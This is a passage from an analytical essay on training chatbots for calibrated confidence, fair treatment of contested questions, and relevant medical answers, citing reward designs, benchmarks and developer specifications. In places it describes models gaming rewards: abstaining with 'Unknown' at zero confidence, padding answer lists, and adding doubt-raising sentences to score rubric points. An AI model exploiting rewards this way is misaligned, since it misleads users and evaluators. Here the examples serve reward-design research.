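A model that states errors flatly needs a penalty for confident mistakes, while one that qualifies everything needs an incentive to give a definite answer when the evidence is good. Many models probably have both faults, on different questions, so a general instruction to sound more or less sure reduces one fault and worsens the other.

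### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model also states a confidence $q$ and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty:

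$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 60% confidence scores 0.84, a wrong one at 60% scores −0.36, and a wrong one at 0% scores 0.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model has no incentive to prefer answers that are certain to be wrong, even though it can be perfectly calibrated about them. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly states $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward. In the chest-pain case, the expected reward is 0.20 for "embolism, 45%" and 0.06 for "strain, 25%".

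They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both of the passages from many of the questions. They compared it with the same model trained only for correctness:

| Measure | Trained for correctness | Trained with RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
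| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |

For the model trained only for correctness, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Most of the improvement was also in calibration rather than resolution. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and said "62%" about every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's score of 0.21 is only slightly better. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which is far below the 0.46 of the model trained for correctness but still large for anyone relying on its stated confidence.

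The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, so naming lupus at 0% scores higher than naming embolism at 45%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. They also describe a model that gave up on a question by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0, which is perfectly calibrated but gives the reader no information.

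Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the correctness term changes the expected reward to $2p^2 - p$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a model does best to give up on exactly those questions. On a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. In mathematics, it fell to almost zero on one set of difficult problems but hardly changed on an easier set.

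Tan and colleagues also designed asymmetric rewards. Honest confidence still earns the most, but one version penalizes slight overstatement less than slight understatement, and another does the reverse. Models trained on them generally tended toward overstatement or understatement as intended, so developers could choose the version that counteracts their model's existing bias.

These rewards only work for claims that turn out true or false, so they can't be used for disputes about values. They also work on numbers, while patients mostly read prose. To reward verbal hedges, developers would first have to convert them into numbers, and a grader biased for or against hedged wording would distort the result.

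### A list with a confidence for each answer

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists. In Multi-Answer RLCR, the model gives $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence, and the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right. This looks like what answer B needs, since a model would have to state how likely lupus is as well as mention it.

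An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to give three diagnoses for each case in DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can count as correct. Its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a model trained with single-answer RLCR (0.77 against 0.65 on the study's measure) and took less than half as many tokens to produce. But its first diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a reader who wants the single best guess might prefer single-answer RLCR.

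The confidences were well calibrated on DDXPlus, with an error of 0.01 for the first diagnosis, but not on HotpotQA. There, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, which left no room for the possibility that the right answer was missing, although all three answers were wrong in more than 70% of cases. Answer B could also give the impression that the right cause must be on its list, because it names fifteen.

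Could this reward stop a model from padding its list? Suppose a model adds a worthless answer at confidence 0. The number of right answers doesn't change, and neither does the total of the squared errors, because the new answer's error is zero. But the formula now divides that total by $K+1$ instead of $K$, so the penalty shrinks and the reward rises. For the chest pain, with honest confidences throughout, the expected rewards are:

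| List | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Embolism only | 0.20 |
| Embolism and strain | 0.48 |
| Embolism, strain and pneumonia | 0.66 |
| All six causes | 0.88 |
| All six, plus nine worthless ones at 0% | 0.95 |

The list as long as B scores highest. Giving a worthless cause 1% instead of 0% would barely change the penalty.

Calibration wouldn't limit the length of a list even if the formula added up the squared errors instead of averaging them. A worthless answer at confidence 0 would leave the reward unchanged, and an answer with probability $p$ of being correct would raise it by $p^2$ on average, so no honest addition would lower the expected reward.

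In the experiments, the limit comes from the fixed number of answers. The instructions require exactly $K$ different answers, and a response that breaks the format or repeats an answer loses its reward. Puri and colleagues never let the model choose $K$, so their results contain no padding of this kind. When they trained versions without confidences for two, three, four and five answers, the number of correct diagnoses rose with each increase, so that number doesn't indicate where to stop adding answers.

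A developer who wanted the model to choose the length could add up the squared errors and apply a small penalty for each answer, much as Levi's formula does for guesses. An answer would then be worth including only if $p^2$ exceeded the penalty. With a penalty of 0.02, the chest-pain list would stop after pneumonia, which adds 0.0225. It would leave out aortic dissection, which adds only 0.0001, unless the reward accounted for the harm of missing it.

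## Balance on contested questions and false balance

The chest pain after the flight has one cause, and the hospital will probably find it. People also ask chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment and whether abortion is wrong. A reply to any of these can list several positions, as a differential diagnosis lists several diseases. But it would be a mistake to present several positions on vaccines and autism as plausible, and no test result will ever settle whether abortion is wrong.

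### Settled facts, open questions and disputes about values

It is settled that vaccines don't cause autism, though some people vocally disagree. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02. That is compatible with no effect and leaves room for only a tiny increase. An honest answer to whether vaccines cause autism should therefore say no. It can also explain that the belief came partly from a 1998 paper about twelve children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010, without presenting a case for the belief.

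The effect of minimum wages on employment is an open empirical question. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) examined 138 increases in US states and found that the number of low-wage jobs stayed about the same over the next five years. But *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2022) collected the preferred estimates from US studies, and 79.3% of them pointed to job losses. An honest answer should weight the positions and say what the weight depends on, above all the size of the increase. This is much more useful than saying only that economists disagree. The US Congressional Budget Office weighted the evidence this way in 2019 for a proposed federal minimum of $15 an hour. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure lay between about zero and 3.7 million.

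Abortion is mainly a dispute about values. Two people can agree on every fact about fetal development and still disagree about when a human life acquires a right to protection, or how that right compares with a woman's control of her own body. An honest answer should give the strongest form of each view. A summary such as "Some people object on religious grounds and others believe in choice" identifies two camps but leaves out their reasons. For example, the philosopher Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing a fetus is wrong for the same reason as killing an adult, since it takes away a future of value. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if a fetus is a person, nobody is obliged to keep another person alive with their own body.

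Most real topics mix the three kinds, so each claim within a topic needs to be sorted separately. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay, which no economist can measure. The abortion debate includes the factual claim that abortion causes breast cancer, which a workshop of more than 100 experts at the US National Cancer Institute rejected in 2003. An answer that gave both sides of that claim would be making a factual error, even if the rest of its account were fair.

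### What makes a question contested

Philosophers of education have argued about what makes a question controversial, because teachers must decide what to present as unsettled. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), Michael Hand defends a criterion that Robert Dearden had proposed: a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. The obvious alternative is to call a matter controversial whenever people disagree about it, and a compromise is to count only disagreement among informed people.

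| Question | Do people disagree? | Do informed people disagree? | Does reasonable argument support more than one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | Hardly, but it depends on who counts | No |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for moderate increases |
| Is abortion wrong? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Disagreement alone can't sort these cases, because all three would count as contested. By that test, a campaign could also make a settled question count as open by persuading enough people, whatever its evidence.

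Disagreement among informed people is a better test of whether a question is contested, but somebody has to decide who is informed. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based claim. If a national health agency counts as informed, the question became contested that month, although no new study had changed the evidence. Abortion is difficult for a different reason. Doctors know about pregnancy and philosophers know the arguments, but neither group has the kind of authority on abortion that epidemiologists have on vaccines.

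The criterion of reasonable argument tests what matters, and it handles the CDC's change well. The agency's stated reason was that studies haven't ruled out a link. No study can rule out every possible link between two things, so by that standard we could never call anything harmless. But someone has to judge the arguments, and a person or a model can easily mistake a favourite opinion for the only reasonable one. It is probably sensible to define contested questions by reasonable argument and to treat informed opinion as evidence about whether a question is contested. Where the two seem to conflict, the experts' reasons deserve more attention than the number of experts on each side.

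### What false balance does to an audience

False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Much of the research on it concerns journalism, where giving both sides is a professional habit. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 52.7% gave roughly equal attention to the idea that humans were contributing to warming and the idea that natural variation explained it all. Another 35.3% covered both ideas but emphasised the human contribution, which was the scientific consensus.

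The habit of false balance can change. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged that about 90% accurately represented the human role in climate change.

Experiments suggest that false balance can mislead readers, which counting articles doesn't show. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against, one gave only claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. In the statistical analysis, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the lower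 certainty. The experiment measured opinions just after reading, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted or whether it changed anyone's decision about vaccination.

Adding a sentence about what most experts think may not be enough to correct false balance. Koehler (2016) tested something close to this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Everybody in the experiments saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side. Some people also read two paragraphs of equal length, with comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues where the panel was nearly unanimous and issues where it was split.

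This matters for chatbots because a model can write "most scientists reject this" above two lists of the same length. The sentence is accurate, but readers may infer more from the lists than from the sentence. The layout of answer B in the chest-pain case had the same fault.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how its models should behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the October 29, 2026 version is the eighth. That version drops an older heading, "Seek the truth together", and arranges the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Approaching questions objectively remains a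 strong default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is still a useful guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context, such as laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, though it should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality". For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and answering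 "this is a complex question" would violate the spec.

These rules come close to the three-way sorting above, but the guidance on how much space each view gets is less clear. OpenAI asks the model to allocate attention in proportion to each position's "acceptance and evidential support", but these two standards can conflict. If a third of the public believes something for which there is no evidence, the belief would get several sentences based on acceptance and none based on evidence, and the rule leaves unclear which standard should prevail.

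The examples are also easier than the questions people struggle with. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about many of the new examples in the 2026 version, whose answers he considers overdetermined. One of the older examples asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The model answer gives a paragraph of benefits, then a paragraph of objections, and ends by saying that tax rates involve balancing revenue, efficiency and fairness. Nearly every claim is about what higher taxes "can" or "could" do. Yet whether they discourage investment, and by how much, is an empirical question on which economists have evidence. The answer treats that part as a dispute about values too, and someone who knew nothing about taxation could write the same answer for almost any tax.

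The same version tells the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. In the chest-pain case, C is better than A if the cause is a clot and worse if it isn't, so the choice depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, which a scoring rule would specify. OpenAI also tells the model to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Mandell instead advised doctors to prefer numbers where they exist.

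When a user asks for an opinion, the model should present its reply as subjective, not as uncertain. "I'm not sure whether abortion is wrong" implies that more information might settle the question, which is misleading if the disagreement is really about what matters most.

Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the January 2026 version of their constitution, to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly even if some people won't like it. Anthropic's criterion for contested questions is fuller than OpenAI's because it requires the people who disagree to be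 both reasonable and informed and names both sources of disagreement, but Claude must still decide which questions qualify.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of the behaviour their documents describe. Some evidence also suggests that the public doesn't fully share OpenAI's idea of balance. When OpenAI compared people's preferences with rankings that a model produced by applying the Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. People agreed on objectivity as a principle, but the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the topics where objectivity is hardest to apply.

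### What the even-handedness tests count

Both companies have published tests of political bias. OpenAI's, from October 2025, is called *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways, from a charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative version. A language model then scores each reply for five faults:

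- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models, since replaced, showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that charged liberal questions biased models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press account that Briefly excerpted, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mainly targets behaviours such as taking sides or echoing a user's anger. It also notes, as commercial background, that in July 2025 the Trump administration had ordered that AI systems bought by the federal government show "ideological neutrality".

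A rote list of both sides would do very well on this test because it avoids all five faults. It doesn't dismiss or echo anyone, give an opinion, cover one side more than the other or refuse to answer. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where several legitimate views exist, so a model needn't invent a second side for a settled fact. But giving a weak position too much room isn't one of the faults, so a model that invented a second side anyway would lose nothing.

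In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic described a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's policy. A grader, again a language model, compares the two replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately checks whether each reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example through caveats or "however" statements, and whether the model refused.

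| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

These models are old now, but the middle column is still useful. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the other side less often than Llama 4 but was far more even-handed. That makes sense, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay can fairly expect one, and a model can be even-handed by writing an equally good essay for the opposing side. Mentioning opposing views is different from treating them fairly, and only the paired comparison measures fairness.

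A model that balances by rote would also pass most of this test. If it answered both prompts in a pair with the same template, its answers would be symmetrical, and each would include the opposing view. It might lose some points on refusals, since a list of pros and cons isn't the persuasive essay the user asked for.

Both tests change the political slant of a question and check that the treatment stays level. Detecting false balance requires changing the strength of the evidence and checking that the treatment changes with it. Suppose one question asks whether a modest rise in the minimum wage costs jobs and its partner asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. A good answer should present both sides on the minimum wage and say plainly that the vaccine does not cause autism. A model that writes "experts disagree" out of habit would do so in both answers, and comparing them would reveal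 the habit. A both-sides format used on every question has no resolution, in the sense used for hedges, because it doesn't distinguish contested questions from settled ones. Neither company's political test includes such pairs.

### Whether a model should say what it thinks

Should a model asked about abortion give its own view if the facts are settled and only the values are in dispute?

The usual argument for reticence starts from the user's autonomy. OpenAI treats forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and describes an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. It also says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality" very broadly.

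The concern is more serious at scale, because a friend with strong views on abortion influences only a few people, whose other friends may think differently, while a single model gives much the same view to millions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that even indirect influence can work. In the study, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. People's views on abortion are probably harder to move than their views on this milder topic, but a small shift across millions of users could still matter.

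On the other side, declining to give an opinion can be evasive. In one of OpenAI's approved examples from 2025, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and it says it has no opinions. In another, a user insists that it pick a side, and it flips an imaginary coin. If training has in fact given a model a consistent leaning, "I don't have any opinions" is inaccurate, and the leaning may still affect which arguments the model finds and how well it puts them. Readers can allow for a bias that is stated openly. OpenAI itself argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo, and it's not obvious why this wouldn't also apply to discussing the topic but withholding an opinion. The company also can't avoid taking positions altogether, since someone had to decide that slavery is closed to debate and euthanasia is open.

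Anthropic's constitution suggests a better way to be reticent. Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This keeps Claude's influence small without requiring it to claim falsely that it has no view. It also fits the constitution's argument, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that Claude's influence on society makes honesty more important for it than for any one person.

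Reticence seems right as a default for disputed values, mostly because of the scale at which models are used. But the model need only withhold its conclusion. It can still correct false claims, say which argument answers which, and show what a premise implies: "If you think a fetus has the same right to life as a child, then the hard question is whether anyone must sustain it with their own body." Such an answer makes substantive claims without taking a side. If a model uses reticence as a reason to say that there are many views and the decision is personal, it has given the equivalent of answer D on a moral question.

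### When "mentions opposing views" earns points

A rubric writer who wants fair answers may well add the criterion "mentions opposing views". It is easy to grade, and on abortion it does some good, because one-sided answers lose points. A hypothetical rubric for the question about vaccines and autism could use the same criterion, with 5 points for saying that vaccines don't cause autism, 3 for citing good evidence and 2 for mentioning opposing views.

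| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the verdict and the Danish study | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Does the same, then adds "However, many parents and some doctors disagree, and the debate continues" | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Gives the Danish study and the opposing view, with no verdict | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The rubric does its main job, since an answer that drops the verdict loses many points. But the answer that gives the right verdict and then undermines it scores highest, so training on this rubric would favour adding the sentence that undermines the verdict.

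A criterion against false statements wouldn't catch false balance, because every sentence in a falsely balanced answer can be true. Many parents and some doctors do disagree, and the debate does continue, but the answer misleads by giving the dissent more prominence than the evidence supports.

An honest answer can also earn the 2 points. It might say that some parents suspect the vaccine because the signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive it, but that autism is no more common among vaccinated children. This mentions the opposing view, explains it and shows why it is wrong. But an answer that only adds "However, some disagree" would earn the same points, and adding that phrase takes no knowledge of vaccines because, like a safety disclaimer, it fits any question.

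The criterion would therefore have to be conditional on the kind of claim in dispute. Raising or lowering its weight wouldn't be enough, because the same weight that rewards a fair hearing for both sides on abortion also rewards doubt about vaccines.

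## Relevance to the person's case, and asking instead of listing

Like "However, some disagree", B's explanation of asbestosis can be true without having any connection with the person who asked.

One can define an item as relevant if including it would change what this person believes or does. Every new fact changes some belief, so the belief should bear on the question or on a decision the person faces. The change should also be for the better. B, for example, changes its reader's beliefs for the worse by suggesting that lupus is the most likely cause. The test applies in advance, as it did for the value of breadth, so "Go to hospital today" belongs in the answer even if this reader has already called a taxi.

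### Grice on saying too much

The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), treats conversation as cooperative and sets out maxims that people expect one another to follow. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Grice compares talk with practical help. If you need four screws to mend a car, a helper should hand you four, rather than two or six. If you are mixing a cake, you don't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. Similarly, advice about living with blood thinners may be useful to the person with chest pain later, but they don't need it yet.

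Grice wasn't sure that "no more" deserved to be a maxim, since saying too much might only waste time. But he also noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that hearers may assume it has a point. B has this effect, since someone who finds asbestosis in a reply to their own message may well wonder what they wrote that suggested it.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat truthfulness as the effect of words on a listener's beliefs and relevance as the effect on the listener's actions. In their experiments, people choosing what to communicate cared about both and gave up some of each when the two conflicted.

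A sentence can therefore be true and related to the question but still useless. "The thigh bone is the longest bone in the body" is true but unrelated, while "Asbestosis can cause pain on breathing" is both true and related. "Get someone else to drive you" is useful, even though it isn't about causes. A grader can check truth against medical knowledge and relatedness against the question, but it needs information about the person to judge usefulness.

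### The same question from different people

A junior doctor and the frightened passenger could send a chatbot the same description of the pain but need different answers. The doctor's answer should mention pericarditis, because the doctor can order a heart tracing to look for it. The passenger can't order one, and needs to hear about going to hospital instead. Neither answer should mention asbestosis. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the general point that Grice's maxims require different things in different contexts, so they can't guide a language model by themselves.

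Some physicians' criteria are meant to supply the context. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has a list of 73 general criteria that physicians use to write rubrics for particular cases. One is whether the system assesses how much medicine the user knows. Another covers constraints such as money, mobility and distance from a hospital. A third, which answer D would fail, is whether the system avoids offering "please consult a physician" in place of substance.

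A long answer doesn't serve both readers, because the passenger can't tell which parts to skip. As *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) explains, picking out the relevant parts of an answer that includes too much requires the knowledge the answer was supposed to provide.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found signs of this even with short lists. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain them and what to do. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since replaced. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. These participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds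 to three-quarters of conversations, but only about a third of these participants' final answers included one. A list of fifteen conditions would be unlikely to help them choose better.

Someone writing a literature review, however, could fairly complain about answer A. They have to decide which causes to cover and what to read, so familial Mediterranean fever belongs on their list, especially if they would never have thought of it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a helpful speaker as one who leads the listener to better choices. It stresses that these choices can be very abstract, so deciding what to cover in a review counts even if the reviewer isn't about to do anything practical.

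That latitude could also excuse padding, because almost any fact might interest somebody, so the request has to set the limit. A reviewer who asks for every reported cause wants a broad answer, but the passenger didn't ask for one. B is a poor answer even for the reviewer, because it doesn't separate common causes from rare ones or point to any evidence.

### Uncertainty that a question can remove

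Grice's maxims often conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. A speaker may not be able to say as much as the listener wants without going beyond the evidence. Answer C deals with this conflict by overstating, and Answer D by saying almost nothing. A chatbot can also ask for more evidence.

Asking helps only with reducible uncertainty, which missing information would remove. Irreducible uncertainty remains whatever the person adds. HealthBench has this distinction built into it. As Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) explain in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians agreed on a category for each prompt in one part of the benchmark:

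- some reducible uncertainty, from missing context or ambiguous phrasing
- only irreducible uncertainty, from genuine medical ambiguity
- no uncertainty

A separate set of labels records whether a prompt gives enough context. The benchmark also has 34 "consensus criteria" for behaviour its physicians strongly agreed on. *RubricsTree* (2026) lists emergency referral and responding appropriately under uncertainty among them. The categories allow the same behaviour to be scored differently in different cases, so a response can earn credit for asking a question when context is missing and for answering plainly when it isn't. Prompts with reducible uncertainty make up 40% of the graded cases that have these labels, and physicians disagree about them more often than about the rest.

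*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme, developed with physicians, but calls uncertainty irreducible when nobody can resolve it remotely, without an examination or a test. Whether the passenger has a clot is irreducible in this sense, even though a hospital could settle it with a scan, so the term doesn't match what HealthBench means by genuine medical ambiguity. Together, the two schemes suggest asking for the missing fact if the person is likely to know it, sending them for a test if only a test can supply it, and setting out the options if medicine has no settled answer.

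Clinicians' preferences fit this fairly well. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) studies AI systems that prescribe drugs and pass uncertain cases to a clinician. It reports that in a scenario with irreducible uncertainty, 71.0% of clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. With reducible uncertainty, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted the system to abstain.

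### What a question is worth

A clot in the lung can start in a leg. *Emergency Department Management of Suspected Calf-Vein Deep Venous Thrombosis* notes that even clots in the calf, which are usually less dangerous, can spread or travel. So the chatbot might ask the passenger whether one calf is swollen.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people with an embolism have a swollen calf, compared with 5% of people with any of the other causes. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so a swollen calf multiplies the odds of embolism by six. Real tests can be this informative. In *Role of Transthoracic Lung Ultrasonography in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a positive ultrasound raises the probability of embolism from 16.2% to 55%, which also implies a ratio of about 6.

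The passenger's odds of embolism start at 45 to 55, or 0.82. Multiplying by 6 gives 4.9, which is a probability of 83%.

| Cause | Before asking | Calf swollen | Calf not swollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 45% | 83.1% | 37.6% |
| Muscle strain | 25% | 7.7% | 28.4% |
| Pneumonia | 15% | 4.6% | 17.0% |
| Pericarditis | 9% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Aortic dissection | 1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
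| **Causes needed to reach 90%** | **4** | **2** | **4** |

If the calf is swollen, a writer who wants to be 90% sure of naming the true cause can list two causes instead of four. But only about 16% of such passengers would say it is swollen, so the writer will more likely still need to list four.

A shorter list isn't necessarily worth the trouble of asking. *Value of Information* (2026) measures a question $q$ by how much its answer should improve the decision:

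$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a EU(a\mid y)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $a$ is an action and $EU$ is its expected utility. The first part is the value of choosing after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of choosing now. The question is worth asking if the difference exceeds the utility lost by asking.

Suppose a trip to hospital counts as 1 unit of harm and staying at home with a clot counts as 40. For the passenger, the expected harm of staying is 0.45 × 40, or 18. If the calf is not swollen, the expected harm is still 15. Going to hospital is better either way, so the question has no value for this decision.

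Now take someone who spent the weekend moving furniture and has only a 2% chance of a clot. The expected loss from staying is 0.8, which is less than the loss from the trip. But if a calf is swollen, the probability rises to 11% and the expected loss from staying rises to 4.4, so this person should go. Asking whether a calf is swollen lowers the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.615, so the same question is now worth 0.185 units.

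*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) draws this distinction by comparing questions chosen for their value with questions chosen for information gain, or how much they reduce uncertainty. The calf question reduces the passenger's uncertainty without improving their decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets a wider limit, under which an answer can't have positive information value if it changes no belief, permission or later action. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) suggests that people follow a related principle, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information.

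### Answering first and asking second

Since the passenger should go to hospital whatever the calf looks like, the advice should come before the question:

"Go to an emergency department now, and don't drive yourself. The most likely cause is a clot in the lung. Is one of your calves swollen or sore? If so, tell the staff when you arrive."

The question is useful even if the passenger never replies, because the hospital can act on the answer, though the chatbot can't. Lyu and colleagues similarly recommend combining targeted questions with conditional advice about when to seek care in possible emergencies. Conditional advice can also make a question unnecessary. For example, a chatbot that says "If nobody can drive you, call an ambulance" doesn't need to ask whether anybody can.

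Asking first is better when the person's answer could reverse the advice and a short wait does no harm. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the chatbot should ask for the child's weight before naming a dose.

People often don't know which details matter. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations between users and models and found that 16 opened with only part of the information needed. In 7 of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

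In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google studied how people react to such questions. In the first of four studies, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered at once. In the second, the questions came with longer answers, sometimes mid-answer, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. A question added to B would probably go unanswered too, so padding can also keep the chatbot from getting the information that would have shortened its list.

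In the largest study, 130 people used both an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that asked questions in one column while showing its best current answer in another. They found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two-column layout may explain part of the result. The studies measured what people thought of the conversations, so they don't show whether anyone made a better decision about their health.

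### Rewarding only the sentences an answer needs

In October 2026 Ryu and colleagues introduced FORK, a reward meant to discourage unnecessary content. A language model first splits an answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings. For each criterion the answer meets, a grader identifies the units that contribute, and those units share one point equally. If four sentences contribute to the same criterion and no others, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence that contributes to several criteria gets a share of the point for each.

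The grader then chooses a threshold for the whole answer, and any unit below it counts as unnecessary. Its instructions allow a low threshold when the question calls for a list, which would suit the literature review. They also tell the grader to strike out later repetitions. Separately, it judges whether each unit is factually correct. Precision, $P$, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage, $R$:

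$$\text{Reward}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to coverage, and a $\beta$ below 1 gives more to precision.

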